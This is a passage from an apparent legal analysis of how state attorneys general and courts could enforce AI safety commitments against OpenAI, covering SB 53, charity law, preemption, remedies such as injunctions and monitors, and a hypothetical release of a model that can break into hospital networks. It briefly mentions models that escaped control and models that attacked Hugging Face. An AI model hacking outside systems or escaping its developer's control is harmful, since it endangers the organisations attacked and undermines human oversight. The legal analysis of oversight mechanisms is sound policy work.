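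California's best argument would be that the lab violated SB 53 from 10 to 31 March. The law requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and during those three weeks the only published version contained the old promise. The lab would answer that the 30-day period allows a change to take effect before publication. The statute's text does not settle the question. The lab would have a bigger problem if it had told a customer on 15 March that it was following its published framework, because that would be a false statement about compliance. It would also be in trouble if it had attributed the edit to new scientific evidence but its managers' messages showed that they wanted to meet a launch date.

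Real developers have made similar changes. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds. SB 53 at least forces large developers to make such changes openly and give a reason, which helps customers, journalists and legislators. The law may also discourage developers from making precise promises, because vague ones are harder to break.

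The Foundation's directors cannot change its charitable purpose in this way. A court would normally have to approve any change, and competitors' lower standards would not justify one.

If the lab in the example were OpenAI, charity law might therefore restrict an edit that SB 53 permits. The framework is not part of the charitable purpose, so no court would have to approve the new wording. But the attorney general could claim that members of the Safety and Security Committee had breached their duty to the mission if they let the company drop the promise in order to protect revenue, rather than because they had made an informed judgment that other safeguards were better. No attorney general could bring that claim against the directors of Google or Anthropic.

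### Federal preemption

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law on the same subject, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. SB 53 similarly overrides recent rules by Californian cities and counties on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the order suggests leaving child safety to the states. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the government would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution, an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation.

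One constitutional argument is that a state may not burden interstate commerce too heavily. The US Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 also affects companies outside California, but that alone would probably not invalidate it.

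Congress could preempt state AI laws much more clearly. In July 2025 it rejected a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them, which California Attorney General Bonta says he had opposed in several letters. The White House sent Congress recommendations for a national AI policy in March 2026 (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*), but legislators were still deadlocked in August. In September OpenAI's Lehane wrote that several serious proposals on frontier safety were taking shape. OpenAI supports preempting state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks" once a comprehensive federal framework is in place (OpenAI, 2026). That wording would clearly cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

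It would be much less likely to cover charity or corporate law. A charity's directors must serve its purpose whether it runs a hospital or controls an AI company, and courts usually expect Congress to be clear when it wants to displace a traditional area of state law. The main danger for the states would be in how they used that law. If a judge ordered a halt to a model's release based on the Foundation's mission, OpenAI could argue that the order was in effect a regulation of frontier safety.

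*American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995) suggests how courts might treat the memorandum. Passengers sued the airline for reducing the value of frequent-flyer miles they had already earned. Federal law barred states from enforcing laws related to airlines' prices, routes or services. The US Supreme Court held that this blocked the passengers' claims under a state consumer-fraud statute but not their claim for breach of contract, because a contract claim held the airline only to its own promise.

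By the same reasoning, a broad preemption law could block California's consumer-protection claims against OpenAI but leave the memorandum enforceable. OpenAI might answer that the memorandum was not an ordinary contract, because OpenAI signed it to stop two regulators from opposing its recapitalization. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating whether preemption covers laws that apply to every industry and agreements between companies and states.

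## What a court can order

Winning a lawsuit against an AI lab only helps if the judge can order something that makes the lab safer. Under SB 53, a judge can order little beyond a penalty. Judges have more choice in charity cases because these belong to equity, the part of the law where judges can fit an order to the problem instead of just awarding money. Judges normally pick the mildest order that will work, and they have rarely imposed the harshest ones on a large charity.

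### Declarations and accounts

The mildest remedy is a declaration, in which a judge rules on what a law or document means but doesn't order anyone to act. The plaintiff has to show that the dispute isn't hypothetical. Either party to the memorandum, the state or the Foundation, could ask for a declaration. An obvious question to raise is whether the Safety and Security Committee can stop a dangerous test or only a release. If a judge declared that it can stop a test and OpenAI then ignored the committee, California could ask for an injunction with the main legal question already settled.

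An accounting requires people who look after a charity's property to show what they did with it. The attorney general can ask for one, and so can anyone else with standing to enforce the trust. The plaintiff must show that the defendants were responsible for the property and that nobody can work out what happened to it without their records. A judge could order the Foundation to trace the intellectual property that it moved to its for-profit arm in 2019, or to list its dealings with companies in which its directors hold shares. Because an accounting concerns property, it would reveal little about escaped models, and subpoenas are better for investigating those.

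### Injunctions and the Hershey sale

An injunction can last a few days (a temporary restraining order), until trial (a preliminary injunction) or indefinitely (a permanent injunction). To get a permanent one, a plaintiff must win the case and usually show that the wrong is likely to continue and that money would not remedy it. The attorney general can ask for an injunction under charity law or consumer law. A Foundation director could also ask for one, if section 5142 covers the Foundation.

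Preliminary injunctions matter most for AI safety because a trial may be years away and a lab can release a model within hours. A federal judge grants one only if the plaintiff will probably win and would probably suffer irreparable harm before trial without it, and the balance of hardship and the public interest favour the order. California state judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer before trial, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker one on the other.

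The Supreme Court of California made the test easier for governments in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983). If a law specifically provides for injunctions and the government will probably prove a violation, the judge presumes that denying the injunction would harm the public more than granting it would harm the defendant. This presumption should help California under the Unfair Competition Law, but not with a claim that OpenAI broke the memorandum, because the memorandum is a contract.

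Judges have used this power against large technology companies. In August 2020 a San Francisco judge ordered Uber and Lyft to stop treating their California drivers as independent contractors while the state's lawsuit continued. The companies warned that they might shut down in the state. An appeals court suspended the order during the appeal and upheld it in October, but the order never took effect because voters exempted the companies from the underlying law in November.

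The closest precedent for stopping a charity from giving up a business is a 2002 case in Pennsylvania. The trust that pays for the Milton Hershey School, a boarding school for needy children, held 77% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey Foods but 31% of its common stock, according to Fox News' *Trustees Contest Court Order Blocking Sale of Hershey Foods*. The OpenAI Foundation likewise controls OpenAI Group with a minority of the shares. On 25 July the public learned that Hershey's trustees wanted to sell, and the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked for an injunction to block the sale on 23 August, and Judge Warren Morgan granted it on 4 September.

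Fisher did not have to prove that a sale would lead to layoffs. A former head of the company testified that they were likely, and Morgan compared undoing a completed sale to putting a broken egg back together. Morgan thought it was enough that the case raised "substantial legal questions". Gonzalez Rogers required more of Musk and refused him an injunction because his chances of winning were a toss-up. Morgan also questioned whether a premium on the share price was fair compensation for giving up permanent control. A judge could ask the same question if the Foundation decided to give up its Class N stock.

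An appeals court upheld the order two weeks later. Colins (2002), writing for the majority in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*, held that Morgan had needed only "apparently reasonable grounds" to issue it. Judge Pellegrini dissented, arguing that an attorney general is not a co-trustee and should not challenge a deal until the trustees have agreed to it. The trustees abandoned the sale that month. Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board* reports that Morgan lifted the injunction in October but ordered the trustees to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any future plan to sell control. OpenAI accepted a similar duty in the memorandum.

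Fisher was running for governor at the time, and *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2007) argues that he used charity law badly. It estimates that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million that would have belonged to the trust. These estimates are rough because they rely on a single company's share price. But the criticism is fair, because Fisher was mainly protecting jobs in the town of Hershey, while the trust exists to support the school. An attorney general who stopped a dangerous AI release would have a stronger case, since the people he was protecting would also be the charity's beneficiaries.

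### Enforcing promises and appointing a monitor

Specific performance is an order to do what a contract requires. To get it, California would have to show that OpenAI broke a valid contract, that money would be a poor substitute for the promise, and that the promise is definite enough for OpenAI to know exactly what to do. Money is a poor substitute for a committee's power to stop a release. California would have more trouble showing that vague terms, such as the promise about teenagers, are definite enough.

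Only the parties can ask for specific performance of the memorandum. The committee's approval right comes from a separate contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group, which the Foundation could ask a court to enforce.

A judge who doubts that a defendant will obey an order can appoint a monitor, an outsider who inspects the organization and reports to the court. The plaintiff normally has to show that an ordinary order would not be enough, for instance because the defendant hid earlier violations. At an AI lab, a monitor would need engineers, access to test records, and permission to interview staff privately.

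New York failed to get a monitor for the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights nonprofit governed by New York law. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the NRA in 2020 over money its executives had spent on themselves. In February 2024 a jury found that the group had failed to administer charitable funds properly. Justice Joel Cohen still refused to appoint a monitor, because he thought it would cost too much and intrude on an organization engaged in political speech. His final judgment that December required governance reforms and a court-approved compliance consultant, according to ABA Journal's *NRA must hire court-approved compliance consultant*.

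OpenAI would find the argument about speech harder to make, because a hacking test is not political advocacy. It could object that a monitor might leak valuable secrets, but a judge could require the monitor to keep them confidential.

### Repayment and lost profits

A judge can order directors and officers to repay what their misconduct cost a charity. The plaintiff, usually the attorney general or a fellow director, must prove a breach of duty and a resulting loss. Wayne LaPierre, who ran the NRA for decades, and its former finance chief had to repay $6.35 million plus interest, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Court Rules NRA Must Undertake Reforms* (2024). LaPierre owed about $4.3 million of that, because he had already returned roughly $1 million of the $5.4 million the jury held him responsible for.

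Ordering repayment works better for self-dealing than for recklessness. If OpenAI paid a director's company $500 million too much for chips, a judge could calculate the loss. But a reckless release might raise the value of the Foundation's shares, leaving the Foundation with no loss to recover even if the release endangered everyone else.

Disgorgement avoids that problem because the plaintiff has to show what the defendant gained rather than what anyone lost. Since 2024 California's attorney general has been able to seek it under the Unfair Competition Law, and the November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI (Xinhua) does so. The state must connect the profits to the violation, which it could do fairly easily if OpenAI sold a model without the checks it had advertised. A judge would still deduct legitimate costs and might find that the model had not yet made a profit. The connection would be much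 harder to show for the models that attacked Hugging Face, since nobody was paying to use them.

### Removing directors

Judges remove directors for serious misconduct but not for mistaken decisions. In California, the attorney general or a fellow director can ask a court to remove a director. Delaware's narrower statute lets a corporation, or a member suing in its name, seek a director's removal after a court has convicted the director of a felony or found that the director breached the duty of loyalty. The statute doesn't mention the attorney general, so Attorney General Jennings would have to rely on her older powers over charities.

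LaPierre resigned shortly before his trial, but Cohen also barred him from returning as an officer or director for ten years. A ban like this stops an executive who resigns while a case is in the news from returning afterwards. Finger Lakes Daily News' *NY Court Upholds $4.3M Judgment Against LaPierre* reports that an appeals court has upheld both the ban and the repayment.

At OpenAI, removal could change who controls the company. If a court removed all nine Foundation directors who also sit on OpenAI Group's board, only Kolter and Christiano would be left. They might then choose the replacements and, through the Class N stock, OpenAI Group's directors. A judge would need strong evidence against each of the nine before removing them all. Removing one or two directors who had hidden a warning from the committee is more plausible.

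### Reversing a deal or moving the assets

A court can reverse a transaction that violated the charity's purpose or that disloyal directors approved on unfair terms. An attorney general or another plaintiff with standing would also have to show that the parties could return to their earlier positions without injustice to outsiders who acted in good faith. Musk wanted the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure, as Goldman reported, but his case ended before the judge had to decide whether that was possible.

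Unwinding the recapitalization would be harder each time OpenAI raises money. It raised another $11 billion in November 2026, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). A judge who thought the Foundation had received too little would probably give it more shares instead. At the November valuation of $1.25 trillion, an extra 1% of OpenAI Group would be worth $12.5 billion. The new shares would compensate the charity, but they would do nothing for safety unless they also strengthened its control.

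If a charity can no longer be trusted with its property or carry out its purpose, a court can move the property to another charity with a similar purpose, usually at the attorney general's request. The best-known transfer of this kind is the conversion of Blue Cross of California, although the insurer agreed to it under pressure from a regulator, without a court order. Blue Cross first argued that it owed the public nothing because it was only reorganizing, and later offered about $100 million. The state agency that licensed health plans did not accept this, and in 1996 two foundations received assets worth more than $3 billion.

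The public received about thirty times the earlier offer because the agency could withhold an approval Blue Cross needed. Bonta and Jennings had similar leverage before the recapitalization. A court order moving the Foundation's assets today would have to include the Class N stock, or the new charity could not stop a release.

### Dissolving the charity

Dissolution ends the organization. An attorney general normally has to prove serious and lasting abuse to get it. New York's two best-known recent attempts had opposite results.

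New York sued the Donald J. Trump Foundation in June 2018, alleging that Trump had used it to help his presidential campaign and settle his companies' legal disputes. The foundation had no employees, and its board had not met since 1999. In December 2018 the foundation agreed to dissolve under a judge's supervision. In November 2019 the judge ordered Trump to pay $2 million for misusing the charity. Eight other charities shared that money and the roughly $1.8 million the foundation had left. The settlement also set conditions for any charity Trump might run in the future.

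Justice Cohen refused to dissolve the NRA in March 2022, before the trial. He ruled that the alleged corruption, even if James proved it, was not the kind of public harm that could justify a "corporate death penalty" (Crowell & Moring, *New York Supreme Court Shoots Down New York Attorney General's Bid*, 2022). He thought fines and restitution could deal with the misspending (Brooklyn Eagle, *Judge blocks NY's bid to shutter NRA, but lawsuit continues*, 2022). He also worried about the free speech of the NRA's millions of members and wrote that dissolution "should be the last option, not the first" (quoted in The NonProfit Times, *Judge Rules N.Y. Can't Dissolve NRA*).

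The NRA had tried to escape the lawsuit by declaring bankruptcy. A federal judge dismissed the petition in May 2021 because the NRA had not filed it in good faith, according to NY Business Divorce's *New York Judge Spares NRA Corporate Death Penalty* (2022). A court would probably also dismiss a bankruptcy petition that OpenAI filed to avoid an attorney general's lawsuit.

The OpenAI Foundation is more like the NRA than Trump's charity, because it makes real grants and has a working board. To answer one of Cohen's objections, a state could argue that failing to control dangerous models harms the public far more than an executive's travel bills do. But dissolving the Foundation would be a poor way to protect people from OpenAI, because investors might end up choosing the directors of OpenAI Group unless the Foundation's Class N stock passed to another charity.

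### Taxes and the loss of exemption

The Internal Revenue Service can punish a charity without a state's help. Anyone can send it a complaint, but only the agency can decide whether to act. It can revoke a charity's tax exemption if the charity breaks the exemption's conditions, though the charity can challenge the decision in court.

If the Foundation lost its tax exemption and then sold $10 billion of shares that had cost it almost nothing, it would owe about $2.1 billion in federal tax at the current corporate rate of 21%. State law would still bind it to its charitable purpose, so the public would lose that money without gaining any new power over the company.

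Federal excise taxes penalize the people responsible more directly. If a public charity gives an insider more than it gets in return, the insider owes a tax of 25% of the excess under section 4958 of the tax code. If the excess is $10 million, the insider owes $2.5 million in tax and must also either return the $10 million or pay another $20 million. A manager who knowingly approved the deal owes 10% of the excess, up to $20,000. These taxes can also apply to deals made through a company the charity controls, so they might cover a contract between OpenAI Group and a director's business.

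Private foundations, which usually depend on one donor or on investments, face stricter rules than public charities. The OpenAI Foundation has filed its tax returns as a public charity. If it lost that status, it would be taxed for owning too much of a business. A private foundation and its insiders may generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock between them, and the Foundation holds all the shares that normally elect OpenAI Group's directors. The tax starts at 10% of the value of the excess and can rise to 200% if the foundation doesn't sell. Selling would end the control that Bonta and Jennings negotiated to preserve, so this sanction would be bad for safety.

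### If OpenAI Group releases a forbidden model

Suppose OpenAI's testers find that a new model can break into hospital networks without help. On Monday 1 February 2027 the Safety and Security Committee forbids the model's release until the company adds safeguards. The managers of OpenAI Group disagree and release it in ChatGPT anyway at 8 am on Thursday 4 February.

#### The claims and the court

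California could sue the Foundation under the memorandum in San Francisco Superior Court. The Foundation might reply that it kept its promise, because the committee had the authority to halt the release and the company ignored the committee. The state would answer that OpenAI promised an "effective" approval right in paragraph 9, and that a right managers can ignore is not effective.

That claim would not bind OpenAI Group, which did not sign the memorandum. The state would therefore add a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, based on OpenAI's public assurances that the committee can stop a release. The Foundation's directors could dismiss the company's board, so if they did nothing, the state could also bring a charity claim against them. The Delaware Department of Justice included the committee's power to halt releases among the conditions it announced, so Jennings's office could go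 to the Court of Chancery.

The Foundation would have the simplest case, under its own contract with OpenAI Group. But most of the directors who would have to approve the lawsuit also sit on OpenAI Group's board. If they refused, Kolter could try to sue as a director under section 5142.

#### The emergency order

California's court rules normally require notice by 10 am on the court day before an emergency hearing. If the state's lawyers called OpenAI within two hours of the release, they could see a judge on Friday. Otherwise they would have to wait until Monday 8 February or persuade the judge to accept shorter notice. A temporary restraining order would usually last until a hearing on a preliminary injunction, which should follow within 15 days, or 22 if there is good reason for delay. The state would not have to post a bond to cover OpenAI's losses if the order turned out to be a mistake,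 but Kolter probably would.

The state would need only a few documents:

- the committee's decision, and the message that delivered it to the company
- the contract setting out the approval right, which OpenAI had to send to the attorney general
- OpenAI's announcement of the release
- a sworn statement from a committee member
- the test results, which the judge could read in private

The judge would have to decide only whether the committee had the authority to make the decision, not whether the decision was right. The test results would still help her compare the harm of leaving the model available with the harm of withdrawing it. OpenAI might argue that withdrawing it would protect nobody because competitors already sold equally capable models. That would not be a defence to breaking the agreement, but it could persuade the judge to refuse an emergency order.

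An appeal could cause the state more trouble than the hearing. In California, an order that forbids something normally stays in force during an appeal, but an appeal automatically suspends an order that requires the defendant to act. An order obtained on Wednesday, before the release, would clearly be a prohibition. After the release, OpenAI would argue that withdrawing the model required it to act. The state could answer that OpenAI runs the model afresh for every request, so the judge would only be telling it to stop. A 2021 ruling by the Supreme Court of California, about a disputed seat on a county board, makes it harder to argue that an order is a prohibition just because it restores an earlier situation. The state would therefore do much better to sue as soon as it learned of the committee's decision.

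#### After the model is public

If the model runs only on computers that OpenAI controls, the company can switch it off within minutes. But users would keep whatever they had already made with it, including any hacking tools, and competitors might have used its answers to train their own models. A judge could order OpenAI to preserve its records, look for misuse and warn the hospitals at risk.

If OpenAI had published the model's weights, as it did with its gpt-oss models in August 2025, nobody could recall every copy. Ordering OpenAI to take the files off its website would slow their spread a little. The judge would then have to focus on the next release, for instance by requiring the committee's written approval before any launch and appointing a monitor to check it. She could also order OpenAI to give up its profits from the model, and remove any Foundation director who had helped the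 managers get around the committee.

### Technical judgments and investors

Judges can check compliance with many useful orders without understanding how a model works. For example, a judge can require that a committee see the test results, that monitoring run during every hacking test, or that no model launch without a signature. OpenAI could object that judges cannot supervise technical safety. This is a good reason not to order a company to "make its models safe", because nobody could tell whether it had obeyed.

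Courts can also use outside experts to oversee a company. In 2002, a federal judge approved a settlement of the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft that created a committee of three software experts. They could read Microsoft's source code and question its employees, and Microsoft paid for them. The oversight lasted until 2011, partly because Microsoft took so long to produce accurate technical documents. The case shows that a court can oversee a complicated technology company, but also that this can take far longer than developing several generations of AI models. Microsoft had also agreed to the committee, and OpenAI might not agree to a similar one.

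OpenAI's investors could object that they relied on the 2025 restructuring when they paid for their shares. This objection is strong against reversing the recapitalization, especially for people who invested after two attorneys general had agreed not to oppose it, but weak against enforcing the conditions of that agreement. Before the 2026 funding rounds, both states had made public the committee's power to halt releases, so investors in those rounds should have known that a charity could restrain the company. In the Hershey case, the judges left the injunction in place even though shareholders stood to lose a large premium.

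### Penalties beside a trillion-dollar company

OpenAI was worth $852 billion in July 2026, according to PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026), and November's funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion. Deutscher also cites a report that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day. The table compares some possible penalties with those November figures. The first and last rows use two ways a court might count violations under the Unfair Competition Law.

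| Penalty | Amount | Share of OpenAI's value | Time to take in as much revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 losses of control, charged to both defendants | $400,000 | 0.00003% | 4 minutes |
| SB 53 maximum for one violation | $1 million | 0.00008% | 11 minutes |
| What Johnson & Johnson paid over pelvic mesh | $302 million | 0.02% | 2 days |
| A million misled people, charged to one defendant | $2.5 billion | 0.2% | 18 days |

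Using the July valuation would make each share about 50% larger, which changes nothing important. California's penalties, at $2,500 per violation, would reach 1% of the company's November value only with five million violations. Critics are therefore right that the penalties are too small to deter OpenAI, unless a judge counts violations by the number of people misled.

An injunction can cost a company much more than a penalty. If a new model would bring in a tenth of OpenAI's revenue, a court order delaying it by a month would cost about $417 million in sales, and a competitor might permanently win some of those customers. OpenAI would also have a reason to fix the problem quickly, because the judge could lift the order once the problem was fixed.

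That reply assumes OpenAI would obey. The fines for disobedience are small too. Deliberately violating an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law costs up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. California's ordinary fine for contempt of court is at most $1,000. But a judge can also jail people for contempt. If an executive refuses to carry out a court order that he is able to obey, such as an order to switch off a model, the judge can keep him in jail until he does.
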